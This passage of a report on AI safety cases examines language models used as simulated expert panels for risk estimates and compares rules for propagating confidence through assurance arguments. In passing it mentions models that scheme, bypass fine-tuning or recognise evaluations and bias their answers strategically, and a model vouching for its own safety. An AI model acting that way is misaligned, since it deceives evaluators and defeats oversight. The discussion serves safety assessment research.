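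The same mistake could make experts too pessimistic about a defence that itself relies on AI, such as automated monitoring for new attacks, so an assessor can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from every estimate. She can ask about a specific model on a specific date, show the panel the latest test results, and ask again when the developer changes the model or gives it new tools. For an inability claim, testing the model is better still, because the experts then only have to judge what the score means outside the laboratory.

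## Language models in place of the expert panel

Human panels are slow and expensive, and few people know both AI and the field in which it might do harm. Researchers have therefore tried using language models in place of the experts. A simulated panel produces estimates within minutes, and researchers can rerun it whenever the evidence changes. It can also produce hundreds of probabilities that look like an expert's, whether or not they are accurate.

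### Fifty instances of GPT-4o-mini

Barrett and colleagues built an early panel of this kind for their cyber safety case, and say they found no previous examples. They ran 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave each one of 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or technology futurist. The procedure imitates a Delphi study:

1. Each instance reads a description of the scenario and gives a probability.
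2. A program calculates the mean and standard deviation of the 50 answers. If the standard deviation is below 10 percentage points, the questioning stops.
3. Otherwise, every instance reads a summary of the answers and gives a new one, for up to five rounds.
4. The program takes a weighted mean. Each instance's weight is the inverse of the standard deviation of its own answers across the rounds.

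The answers vary because of the roles and a high "temperature", a setting that makes a model's output more random. Barrett and colleagues chose 1.5 because the answers were too similar at 0 and useless at 2.

The weighting rule is hard to defend because it ignores why an instance's answers change. An instance whose answers have a standard deviation of 2 points gets five times the weight of one whose answers have a standard deviation of 10. On the removal claim, for example, an expert who drops from 90% to 60% on learning that the head of sales must sign the order would get less weight than one who ignores the news.

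Barrett and colleagues tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Metaculus posted them after 1 December 2023, and GPT-4o-mini's training data ended in October 2023, so the model couldn't have read the answers. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, even though the humans sometimes had more than six months of extra news. Barrett and colleagues say this gives them preliminary confidence in using the method on defeaters.

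A small model with old news probably didn't know more than the humans. Its probabilities were less extreme than theirs, and cautious probabilities can be well calibrated without being informative. Suppose 40 of the 100 events happen. A forecaster who answers 40% every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. A second forecaster says 90% for 40 of the events, of which 34 happen, and 10% for the other 60, of which six happen. Her calibration is slightly worse, because only 85% of her 90% forecasts came true. Comparing calibration alone would therefore favor the first forecaster, even though the second is more informative and has a much better Brier score (0.106 against 0.240, where lower is better).

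In the test, the instances tended to disagree more on questions that the panel got wrong. This pattern could be useful, but it needs checking on more questions because the p-value was 0.053, just short of the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

### Estimates for eight defeaters

Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel how likely eight of the cyber case's defeaters were to be sustained, meaning the doubt would hold up under investigation. They ran the whole procedure ten times, and the table gives the mean and standard deviation of the results.

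| Defeater | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Threat actors' own datasets undermine the evaluation | 73% ± 4 |
| Cyber risks may outpace monitoring | 71% ± 6 |
| Serious attacks may stay undisclosed | 69% ± 5 |
| Aggregated scores miss real capabilities | 68% ± 5 |
| Developers have an incentive not to shut systems down | 67% ± 6 |
| Evaluators may bias tasks under pressure | 66% ± 4 |
| Developers have limited visibility of model enhancements | 62% ± 7 |
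| Models scheme and bypass fine-tuning | 19% ± 5 |

The panel clearly separated scheming from the other seven, but barely separated those seven from each other. Given the spreads in the table, a single run would rank monitoring below shutdown incentives about a third of the time. Some statements are also worded so that they can't be checked. The statement that cyber risks "may" outpace monitoring is true if it is possible that they will, so it isn't clear what the remaining 29% stands for.

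Barrett and colleagues see the small differences between runs as a benefit of an "objective and reproducible pipeline". Reproducibility helps a reviewer, who can rerun the calculation to check whether the developer reported it honestly. But ten runs of the same model only measure how much its answers vary at random, so they can't reveal an error that the model makes every time.

### Scalable Delphi

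The most thorough test so far is *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), from the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany. Each panel has five simulated experts with detailed backgrounds, and another instance of a language model acts as mediator and summarises the arguments between rounds. Nobody can look up the true probability of an attack that hasn't happened, so Lorenz and Fritz test the panels on similar quantities with known values and check whether the estimates improve when the panels get relevant evidence.

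The known values are the success rates of AI agents on three sets of hacking tasks, BountyBench, Cybench and CyberGym. Lorenz and Fritz hid one result at a time, showed the panel the others with a description of each agent, and asked it to estimate the missing one. The table gives the correlation between estimates and true values, and the average error in percentage points. The last row gives the error from guessing the average of the visible results.

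| Panel's model | BountyBench | Cybench | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.97; 5.7 | 0.97; 4.5 | 0.91; 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.95; 6.1 | 0.98; 4.9 | 0.93; 4.9 |
| GLM-5 | 0.96; 6.3 | 0.97; 4.2 | 0.94; 5.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.96; 5.9 | 0.98; 4.0 | 0.92; 5.8 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 0.94; 7.3 | 0.74; 10.8 | 0.86; 6.0 |
| Average of visible results | 12.3 | 20.0 | 16.7 |

Neither caution nor memory explains these good results. For GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 together, the Brier score included a calibration penalty of 0.006 and a credit of 0.040 for distinguishing strong agents from weak ones. An early version of Cybench predates both models' training cut-offs, but when Lorenz and Fritz asked the two models to recall the Cybench results without context, the average errors were 18.9 and 13.4 points.

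The test is easier than judging a leaf claim, though. The panels relied heavily on knowing the agents by name. Without the names and the benchmark descriptions, the correlation fell to −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym, and restoring only the benchmark descriptions hardly helped. On BountyBench, the correlation is partly due to agents being much better at patching flaws than at finding them. Within a single type of task, the correlation averaged 0.71. This part of the study also used only one round of answers, so it tests the models' estimates but not the Delphi feedback.

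On CyberGym, the panels' estimates were least accurate when the hidden agent had done better than every agent they were shown. A developer preparing a safety case for its most capable model yet is in the same position. The panels' ranges were also too narrow to rely on, containing the true value between 39% and 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

### Comparison with human panels

Lorenz and Fritz also used simulated experts to repeat SaferAI's two studies of AI and cybercrime. The pilot was about how much a model would help criminals create malware, and its two human groups differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's estimates were within 5.0 points of the higher group's, and Opus 4.1's were 12.8 points from them. GPT-5.1's must therefore have been at least 11.6 points from the lower group's. Nobody knows which group was right, so GPT-5.1's closeness to one of them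 doesn't show that it was accurate.

In the larger ransomware study, the simulated panels came close to the human medians on probabilities but not on quantities. The scenario has ten criminal groups without AI. For the most capable AI system, the human median rose to 30 groups, GPT-5.1's to 27 and Opus 4.1's to 175. The two models listed the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, so their reasons don't explain why one figure was more than six times the other.

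The third comparison was with a 2019 study in which 22 specialists estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea by 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. The models may have seen that study in training, but for 2050 under strong warming, both gave medians of about 65 millimetres, roughly half the specialists' 120. For 2300, GPT-5.1's median was still about half the specialists' median, while Opus 4.1's was close to it.

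Lorenz and Fritz then gave GPT-5.1 measurements made after the original study, and its medians fell by 11% to 28%. For 2300 under strong warming, the median fell from 1,178 to 941 millimetres. The new data covered at most six years, and for each ice sheet they departed from the earlier trend by only 0.1 or 0.2 millimetres, less than the uncertainties. GPT-5.1 did respond to the evidence, but a drop of 237 millimetres seems large for data this limited. Lorenz and Fritz do not claim that the size of the change was right.

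Murray and colleagues use a simpler version in their method for modelling AI risk. A language model first analyses a benchmark task and what a model able to solve it could do. It then estimates the risk five times, each time in the role of a different cybersecurity specialist, and the method averages the five answers without discussion. The estimates rose with the difficulty of the tasks and changed sensibly when the attackers were more skilled or the targets better defended. As in the later study, the estimates agreed closely with those of one of the two human groups in the pilot.

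The simulated experts differed from the human ones on expected harm, however. They were much more sceptical that a model with a near-perfect score on Cybench would help real attackers, because Cybench consists only of hacking puzzles. They may be right, but if they are wrong, their estimates make the AI system look safer than it is. Murray and colleagues also found that estimates based on two benchmarks differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. They acknowledge that two methods can agree and both be wrong. They hope to predict the results of experiments that compare what people can do with and without AI.

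### Copies are not independent experts

Copies of one model have the same training, so many of their errors are the same and don't cancel in an average. If n answers have equally large errors, and ρ is the correlation between any two of those errors, their average is as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent answers. With 50 instances and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. Even a million instances could never be worth more than 1/ρ independent experts, which here is also two. Nobody has measured this correlation for leaf claims, so 0.5 is only an illustration.

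Giving the copies different roles doesn't seem to help much. In the ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz found that answers from the same model in different roles differed by 2.4 points per question in the first round, while answers from different models in the same role differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the gap between roles shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models shrank only to 4.4. A panel made from one model therefore looks almost unanimous, even though a different model would have given another answer. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round answers and by the disagreement between models.

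Models from different companies can also make the same mistake. One question in the ransomware study was about the average ransom. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000 on average. The human experts took the question to be about victims who pay. In both the GPT-5.1 and the Opus 4.1 panels, four of the five simulated experts multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, the average over all victims. The wording allowed either reading, and when Lorenz and Fritz specified that they meant victims who pay, all ten simulated experts started within 6% of $550,000.

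Discussion made the Opus 4.1 panel worse. The one simulated expert that had used the intended reading estimated $575,000, far above the rest. When it saw the gap, it wrote "I was an outlier on the high side" and lowered its estimate to $275,000. Its counterpart in the GPT-5.1 panel kept its answer and correctly explained why the others' estimates were lower.

The $165,000 never appeared in the Opus 4.1 panel's written explanations, only in the model's reasoning traces, the working that it produces before its answer. A reviewer with only the explanations would have seen some sensible remarks about attackers and no sign of the problem. A developer that uses a simulated panel in a safety case should give reviewers the traces too, although these may not show everything that influenced the answer.

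### How well models forecast in 2026

GPT-4o-mini is a poor guide to what current systems can do. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and that other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute had announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters on its ForecastBench test. De Neufville (2026) explains in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that parity here means the two are statistically indistinguishable. He works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best humans.

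Metaculus runs a separate contest between its professional forecasters and AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant. The gap had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. A team of all 274 systems lost to the professionals by 12.08 points, so adding weaker forecasters to a panel can reduce its accuracy more than the larger size improves it.

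The best AI systems are therefore about as good as the best humans at ordinary forecasting questions. But leaf claims are often conditional. The removal question, for example, is about what a company would do if its safety team confirmed a dangerous new attack, which may never happen. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts the blog consulted expected gradual improvement, but thought the systems were still behind the top superforecasters.

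A conditional forecast also doesn't establish cause. Suppose companies that let an independent authority order shutdowns comply more often than others. They may have been more careful to begin with. Even if a model predicted their behaviour accurately, a developer relying on its forecasts could misjudge how much such an authority would improve the developer's own behaviour.

Another difference is that forecasting systems do well partly because they read far more news than people can, while the best evidence for the removal claim is private, such as drill reports and records of past arguments over withdrawing a product. The developer can supply those documents, but then the answer depends on which ones it chooses. Shutdown disputes inside AI companies also aren't well documented, and Jackson and colleagues cite research in which language models' estimates were biased towards well-documented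 situations. The estimates also varied from one model to another.

One large advantage of language models is that they don't tire. A model could answer 300 seed questions in an afternoon, which no human panel would sit through. Twenty questions are too few to tell 99% accuracy from 95%. With 300 independent questions, an expert who is right 99% of the time would make about three errors, and one who is right 95% of the time would make about 15. A pass mark of at most seven errors would misjudge either of them less than 2% of the time. The main difficulty is finding 300 questions that resemble the leaf claim and aren't in the training data.

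### When a model judges its own safety case

Suppose a developer asks its new model how likely that model is to scheme, and it answers 1%. The answer is reassuring only if the model is honest, which is what the developer is trying to establish. Barrett and colleagues warn against this kind of circular argument in their checklist for safety cases. Their 19% figure for scheming came from asking GPT-4o-mini about language models, so it isn't independent evidence, even if the model wasn't hiding anything.

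A closely related model is only a little better as a judge. It probably learned from much of the same data, so if the new model's developers have overlooked a type of attack that rarely appears in writing, the related model may overlook it too. Jackson and colleagues call the general problem "epistemic circularity". They also worry that more capable models may recognise when they are taking part in an evaluation and bias their answers strategically. A model from another company avoids some of these problems, though the ransom question shows that it may still make the same mistakes.

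The developer has a conflict of interest even if the model is honest. A developer usually gets only one answer from a human panel. Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study with GPT-5.1 in 11 minutes for about $11. At that price, a developer could try 20 combinations of model, wording and evidence, and report the result it liked best. Rewording the ransom question, for example, raised GPT-5.1's first-round median from $180,000 to $575,000 for the least capable AI system. An outside assessor should therefore fix the model, the question, the evidence and the number of runs in advance, and publish every result. The experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe similarly said that an organisation shouldn't provide services to a developer and later audit it.

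### Mixed panels

Some of the 22 participants at that workshop were concerned that simulated experts are new and lack empirical validation, but there was also a strong desire to find out whether they work, because suitable human experts are scarce. Jackson and colleagues add that policymakers may distrust an automated estimate even if it is as accurate as a human one, so they favour combining the two. Barrett and colleagues also favour a combination, and suggest showing a model's predictions and reasons to a human panel. They expect this to bring faster agreement, fewer blind spots and better calibration, but haven't tested it.

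The humans should give their first answers before they see anything from the models, to avoid anchoring. After that, the models' reasons are worth discussing, but their probabilities should stay separate from the humans'. If an analyst averaged the answers of five people and 50 copies of a model, the people would have only 9% of the weight.

Models can also help test the questions before any expert answers them. If a trial run had shown simulated experts splitting between $165,000 and $550,000, the team could have fixed the ransom question before taking the experts' time. Such a check would also have helped SaferAI's pilot.

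People can in turn check the models' estimates. In a similar check, Murray and colleagues sent a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified, along with false reasons. He objected to all three. This was only one test of one expert, but planting false figures is an easy way to find out whether a reviewer is reading the estimates or just approving them.

A developer with hundreds of claims to assess might ask people to judge only those on which different models disagree. That would save effort, but the models largely agreed on the wrong reading of the ransom question. People should therefore also judge any leaf claim whose failure could invalidate the safety case, even when the models closely agree on it.

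## From leaf probabilities to confidence in the top claim

Leaf probabilities, whether from people or language models, affect a deployment decision only through confidence in the top claim. Propagation means calculating confidence in a higher claim from confidence in the claims below it. The arithmetic is simple, but the same leaf probabilities can give near-certainty in the top claim under one rule and about 50% confidence under another.

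Barrett and colleagues tried two rules on the seven-day claim. They assigned the detection claim a probability of 0.6 given its evidence, the revision claim 0.9 and the removal claim 0.8. They assumed these figures for illustration rather than eliciting them from anyone, so the results show how the rules behave but aren't a forecast for any real company.

### Two rules for claims that must all hold

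The seven-day claim follows if the three leaf claims and the side-claim about delay are all true. For any two claims A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A).

If learning that A is true wouldn't change the probability of B, the claims are independent and P(B | A) is just P(B). Repeating this for n independent claims with confidences c₁ to cₙ gives the product rule:

confidence = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ.

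The second rule, the sum of doubts, starts from the ways the argument can fail. It fails only if at least one claim is false, and the probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. If d₁ to dₙ are the doubts in the claims (one minus each confidence), then

confidence ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ),

or zero if the doubts add up to more than 1. Barrett and colleagues say this bound assumes independent claims, but it holds however the claims are related. It is exact only when no two of them can be false together. For two independent claims at 0.90, the product is 0.81 and the bound is 0.80.

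In the example, each leaf claim also has a side-claim. Bloomfield and Rushby, who rework the example, give the leaf claims confidences of 0.48, 0.81 and 0.56 once the side-claims are included, which implies side-claims at 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7. The product is

0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 ≈ 0.218.

The side-claim about delay can only lower this, and Barrett and colleagues report 0.2. The six doubts in the leaf claims and their side-claims add up to 1.3, so the sum-of-doubts bound is zero. This means only that these figures by themselves can't rule out that the developer is sure to miss the deadline.

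Both results are lower than they need to be, because the seven-day claim can be true even if a leaf claim is false. If monitoring takes two days, revision three and removal one, the system is offline after six days even though the detection claim was false. If the developer still met the deadline in a quarter of the cases where at least one leaf claim is false, confidence would be about 0.41 instead of 0.22. To account for this, an assessor could ask the experts how many hours each stage will take and work out the distribution of the total time.

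### How sure each leaf has to be

A developer can also start from the confidence it needs and work backwards. Suppose an argument has seven components, all necessary and equally certain. For 95% overall confidence under the product rule, each component's probability p must satisfy p⁷ = 0.95, so p is 99.27%. Under the sum of doubts, the 5% doubt is divided equally among the seven components, so each needs 99.29%. For 99.9% overall, both rules require about 99.986% per component. The requirement rises quickly with the size of the argument, which may have 500 elements.

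| Necessary components | Each, for 95% overall | Each, for 99.9% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 99.3% | 99.986% |
| 50 | 99.90% | 99.998% |
| 500 | 99.990% | 99.9998% |

Barrett and colleagues think even 99.3% would be extremely difficult to reach for any claim in their fragment. An expert relying only on past emergencies would need 141 successes in a row to justify 99.3%, and nearly 7,000 to justify 99.986%.

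Small calibration errors also compound. If an expert assigns a probability of 0.99 to each of seven independent claims, the probability that all seven are true comes out at 0.93. If claims she rates at 0.99 are true only 95% of the time, that figure should be 0.70.

The components don't all need the same confidence. A claim that only restates a test record adds almost no doubt. If three of the seven components are practically certain, the other four need about 98.7% each. But every necessary component needs at least 95%, however certain the others are.

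The calculation is more useful for deciding where to work next. Raising the detection claim from 0.6 to 0.7 lifts the seven-day result from 0.218 to 0.254, while raising the revision claim from 0.9 to 1 lifts it only to 0.242. *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, which describes the numbers used in a software tool for Assurance 2.0, recommends using them to track the weak and strong parts of an argument and to compare arguments, but not to make the overall decision.

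Accepted doubts accumulate in the same way. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of minor warnings from a code-analysis program, where ten might be acceptable but 100 might not. If each had a 0.1% chance of mattering, 100 of them could add up to 10% doubt. Assessors may either give accepted doubts a probability, like any other leaf, or leave them out of the calculation if they have shown that the combined risk is negligible.

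### Choosing a rule by how the claims relate

In December 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending the product and the sum of doubts for general use, and they published a revised version of the report in March 2026. They object that both rules always give low confidence in the top claim and largely ignore the argument's structure. A claim may rest on several others for quite different reasons. These supporting claims are logically alike, since each must be true, but a calculation of confidence shouldn't treat them alike.

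The new method is based on concerns, which are possible situations in which the parent claim (the one directly above) would be false. Each subclaim eliminates some concerns, and confidence in the parent is the total probability of the concerns eliminated. The rule for calculating that total depends on how much the subclaims overlap.

Subclaims are diverse if they support the same conclusion by different methods that tend to fail for different reasons. Suppose testing gives 95% confidence that some software has no unreachable code, and static analysis gives 90%. If the two are independent, the doubt in the parent claim is the chance that both fail, 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, which leaves 99.5% confidence. For two subclaims at 49% each, this rule gives 74%, but without assuming independence, the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%.

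The rule also assumes that the assessor had no confidence before seeing the evidence. If she started at even odds and the two methods err independently, Bayes' rule gives 99.4%, close to the rule's 99.5%. If she was already 80% confident, the 95% and the 90% both partly reflect that prior, so multiplying the doubts counts the prior twice. The correct figure would then be 97.7%, which leaves more than four times as much doubt as the rule gives.

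Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply by confidence in the side-claim that the methods are diverse. If that confidence is 90%, the result falls from 99.5% to just under 90%, which is less than the 95% from testing alone. Adding favourable evidence shouldn't lower confidence. If the methods turn out not to be diverse, the assessor still has the 95% from testing, so a fairer figure is 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 99%.

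Partitioned subclaims each cover a separate share of the concerns, such as one hazard. The assessor averages the confidences in the subclaims, weighting each by its share of the risk. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, one hazard accounts for 60% of the risk, another for 30%, and everything else, including both hazards at once, for 10%. Confidences of 90%, 95% and 80% in the respective subclaims give an overall confidence of 90.5%.

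One subclaim is contained in another if the other eliminates all the same concerns. The contained subclaim adds nothing, so the parent claim takes the highest confidence of any single subclaim. Bloomfield and Rushby see no reason to build such an argument, but the rule is a safe fallback when nobody can show that supposedly diverse evidence is independent.

In a sequence, the assessor judges each subclaim assuming the earlier ones hold. They then multiply confidence in the first subclaim by confidence in the second given the first, and by confidence in the third given both. The table applies all the rules to three subclaims with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. For the sequence, confidence in the second is 0.89 given the first, and confidence in the third is 0.95 given the first two.

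| Relation between the subclaims | Rule | Confidence in the parent |
|---|---|---|
| All necessary, dependence unknown | Sum of doubts | 0.55 |
| All necessary, independent | Product | 0.612 |
| Sequential | Product of conditional confidences | 0.761 |
| Partitioned, equal weights | Mean | 0.85 |
| Partitioned, unequal weights | Weighted mean | 0.86 |
| Contained | Highest confidence | 0.90 |
| Diverse | One minus the product of doubts | 0.997 |

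(Bloomfield and Rushby print 0.865 for the weighted mean, but their weights give 0.86.)

With the same three leaf confidences, the doubt in the top claim ranges from 0.45 to 0.003, a factor of 150. A developer that needed 0.95 confidence would pass only by calling its evidence diverse. The method also lets assessors adjust a step by a factor they choose. The team should therefore decide how the claims are related, and defend that decision to reviewers, before anyone sees the probabilities.

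If any one subclaim is enough to make the parent claim true, confidence in the parent is at least 0.90, the highest of the three subclaim probabilities. If all three subclaims must be true for the parent to be true, confidence in it is at most 0.80, the lowest of the three.

Averages break that second limit, so they need care. Suppose the next emergency could fall on a working day, at a weekend or on a public holiday, and an expert's confidence in the shutdown differs for each. The weighted average gives the right probability that the company will cope with that one emergency. But the claim that engineers have dealt with every hazard is false if they have missed one. In the two-hazard example, confidence in such a claim can't exceed 80%, and 90.5% is better understood as the share of the risk that the argument covers.

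### Why the seven-day result stays low

Confidence in the seven-day claim remains low under the new rules. Its stages follow one another, and the leaf claims are worded to reflect this. For example, the five days in the revision claim start at detection. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the assumed figures are conditional confidences, so multiplying them gives an exact result without assuming independence. They get 21.8%, leaving out the side-claim about delay. Given those figures, this is the correct probability that all three stages meet their limits.

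Even if every other part of the cyber case were certain, the calculation would give no more than about 22% confidence in a top claim that depended on this fragment. Barrett and colleagues suggest that diverse sub-arguments might give higher confidence. Suppose an outside authority has its own means of switching the system off, provides 80% confidence in removal within a day, and fails independently of the executives. Confidence in removal would rise from 0.56 to 0.91, but confidence in the whole fragment would reach only 0.35. Because confidence in detection is 0.48, the fragment would stay below one half even if revision and removal were certain.

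The questions to the experts have to match the rule. When asking about the revision claim, the facilitator should say "suppose monitoring has detected the attack within a day", because a company that has done that is probably better run than one that might have taken a month to notice. An expert who ignores this will give too low a figure for the later stages.

### Shared causes of error

Whether a shared cause raises or lowers confidence depends on the argument. Suppose a company has an 80% chance of being careful and a 20% chance of being careless. A careful company succeeds at any task 95% of the time and a careless one 40% of the time, so the probability of success at one task is 84%. Once we know which kind of company it is, its successes at different tasks are independent.

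| Three tasks | Treated as independent | With the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| All three must succeed | 0.593 | 0.699 |
| One success is enough | 0.996 | 0.957 |

If all three tasks must succeed, multiplying their probabilities gives too pessimistic a result, because the failures cluster in the careless company. If one success is enough, the same clustering raises the doubt more than tenfold, from 0.4% to 4.3%. An assessor should therefore worry much more about dependence in the second kind of argument. For example, three monitoring channels give less protection than they seem to if the same overworked team reads the alerts from all of them.

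An expert who answers conditional questions can account for a shared cause without special tools. For the three tasks, she would give 0.84 for the first, 0.90 for the second if the first succeeds, and 0.93 for the third if the first two succeed. The product is again about 0.70.

A Bayesian network is worth building when the dependencies are too complex for that. The seven-day claim would need one if commercial pressure affected both revision and removal, the developer's staffing affected detection and revision, and evidence about one drill was relevant to all three. Experts have to fill in a table of probabilities for each variable, and the tables grow quickly with the number of causes. A yes-or-no claim with two yes-or-no causes needs four probabilities, and one with five causes needs 32.

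Bloomfield and Rushby use such networks only for steps with complicated dependencies and use the simpler rules elsewhere. Somebody who understands the system has to draw the network. Software can't generate a useful one from the diagram of a safety case, because the diagram doesn't record which claims share a cause. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest first calculating the result three times, treating the subclaims as independent, then as nested, then as separate. If the decision would be the same each time, the network isn't worth the effort.

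Bloomfield and Rushby's software-testing example shows the danger of skipping this step. Averaging invented confidences of 97% that the software passed its tests, 99% in the specification and 92% in the test oracle gives 96% confidence that the software is correct. But these claims don't divide the risk into separate shares, since a bad specification can spoil both the oracle and the software. Bloomfield and Rushby use a Bayesian network for this reason.

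### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

For NASA, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve propagation techniques in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. The techniques' inventors had mostly shown one example with a plausible-looking answer. Graydon and Holloway changed those examples slightly and got implausible answers from nine of the twelve. Of the other three techniques, two had no worked example to start from, and one had an example that didn't suit the exercise.

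One technique, which uses Dempster-Shafer theory, gave a system with 21 hazards a score of 0.801 for safety. Graydon and Holloway then cut the rating of the evidence on one hazard from 0.80 to 0.05. The score fell only to 0.765, and the argument still counted as acceptable under the technique. When they relabelled 19 of the well-supported hazards as a single hazard, the score dropped to 0.079, although the system and the evidence hadn't changed.

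With another technique, confidence that the system was safe barely depended on confidence that the list of hazards was complete. It was 86.4% when confidence in the list was 0.1%, 89.5% when it was 85%, and 90.0% when it was 99.9%. A third technique recorded how often failures happened separately from how bad they were, without recording which failures were frequent. As a result, it couldn't distinguish between two systems even though one carried about a million times the risk of the other.

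Bloomfield and Rushby reply that an assessor using Assurance 2.0 would never run these calculations. A claim with very poor evidence doesn't count as true, so the argument goes back to its authors before anyone assigns a number. Their rules also treat the hazard list as a side-claim and multiply by the confidence in it. With 90% confidence in the other claims, the three cases give 76.5%, 89.9% and about 0.1%, which are far more sensible results.

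The reply deals with the extreme cases, but it relies on a threshold. An assessor who decides that a claim at 0.05 isn't true, and one at 0.95 is, has drawn a line somewhere between them. The line may be informal, but it produces the verdicts that the reply attributes to logic.

Suppose she sets the threshold at 0.90. An argument with 21 necessary claims, 20 at 0.99 and one at 0.90, then passes on every claim. The plain average is 0.986, compared with 0.990 if the weak claim had been as good as the rest. The threshold reduces the masking that Graydon and Holloway complained of but doesn't remove it. The product is 0.74, which reveals the problem, and Bloomfield and Rushby still recommend the product and the sum of doubts as supplementary checks for this reason.

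The top claim can remain doubtful even when every leaf claim passes its threshold. If n necessary claims each just reach a threshold t, summing their doubts guarantees a confidence of only 1 − n(1 − t) in the top claim. With 21 claims at 0.95, this is below zero, so it guarantees nothing. A sensible threshold for the leaves therefore depends on their number and the confidence the decision needs, which means doing the backward calculation, or something like it, before declaring any leaf claim true.

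The seven-day example shows how easily an assessor can skip the check. At 0.48, the detection claim is more likely false than true, and both defeaters are unanswered. By Bloomfield and Rushby's own standard, the fragment should have gone back for revision, but they propagate its confidences to illustrate the method. That is fine for a demonstration, but a developer in a hurry could do the same in a real safety case.

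The objection about relabelling hazards also holds in part. Averaging one claim at 95% and one at 50% gives 72.5%, but splitting the first into ten claims at 95% raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, and answer that if a developer divides a test campaign into ten parts, each part gives less confidence than the whole. That is true of evidence but not of hazards, since a tenth of a hazard is no harder to deal with than all of it. Their own weighting by risk is the better defence, because if the ten smaller claims together keep the original claim's half of the weight, the average stays at 72.5%.

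Graydon and Holloway expected people to dismiss their counterexamples as unrealistic, so they reused the inventors' own inputs where they could. They ask for tests of whether different assessors get similar results from the same argument, whether different acceptable arguments for the same system score about the same, and whether systems with lower scores have more accidents. Only two of the twelve techniques came with any empirical evidence: an experiment on 31 master's students and a survey of 21 experts who had watched a presentation. Bloomfield and Rushby's reply consists of calculations, so it doesn't provide the tests Graydon and Holloway ask for.

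### Carrying uncertainty up the argument

The most recent proposal, *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, May 2026), keeps ignorance separate all the way to the top claim. It gives each claim, assumption and item of evidence a subjective-logic opinion, made up of belief, disbelief and uncertainty. The analyst picks an operation for each step according to its purpose: one for claims that must all hold, another for alternatives of which any one is enough, and a third for pooling several sources on the same claim.

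Each link also has an explicit warrant, which consists of two further opinions, one on the conclusion if the premise is true and one if it is false. In the worked example, a true premise gives 0.95 belief in the conclusion and 0.05 uncertainty, and a false premise gives complete disbelief. Three items of evidence with beliefs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 lead to a top-level opinion of 0.74 belief, 0.05 disbelief and 0.21 uncertainty. Perfect evidence would raise the top-level belief only to 0.86, and the remaining shortfall comes from the links. A decision-maker can use this comparison to see whether to gather more evidence or improve the argument.

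The example also includes a claim with no evidence. It was one of two sources for the same conclusion, and the pooling operation left the other source's opinion unchanged. That is reasonable if the unsupported source was optional. If the developer had promised both, the top-level figure would not show that one was missing, so reviewers still need to check the argument itself.

When an argument covers separate hazards, Herd and colleagues require every claim to hold and so multiply the probabilities, whereas Bloomfield and Rushby would take a weighted average. For three hazards at 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, with no uncertainty in the opinions or the links, multiplying gives 0.612 and averaging gives about 0.85. Multiplying is the safer choice when the parent claim says that the developer has dealt with all the hazards.

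Separating out uncertainty doesn't solve the problem of shared causes. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that several of their operations assume independent evidence, and that real cases often violate this assumption, for example when several measurements use the same dataset or AI model. Experts would also have to give two opinions for each link, or about 1,000 judgements on the links alone for an argument of 500 elements. Setting the second opinion to complete disbelief every time, as the example does, halves that number, but it makes every premise necessary and brings back the low confidence that the product rule gives in long arguments.

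## Why the threshold must depend on what failure would cost

Suppose the calculation leaves an assessor 95% confident that deploying an AI system poses no unacceptable risk. Whether that is enough depends on what would happen if the claim were false. A sufficiency threshold is the minimum confidence needed to accept a claim or deploy a system. The simplest way to set one is to compare the average result of deploying with the result of holding back.

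Let p be the confidence in the top claim. If the claim is true, deployment brings a benefit B. If it is false, deployment causes a net loss H. Holding back brings nothing either way. On average, deployment is worth

pB − (1 − p)H,

which is positive only when

p > H / (H + B).

The odds of success, p/(1 − p), must be greater than H/B. If the harm from failure would be nine times the benefit of success, confidence must exceed 90%, and if it would be 999 times the benefit, confidence must exceed 99.9%.

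| Loss as a multiple of the benefit | Confidence required | Doubt allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 90% | 10% |
| 99 | 99% | 1% |
| 999 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 9,999 | 99.99% | 0.01% |

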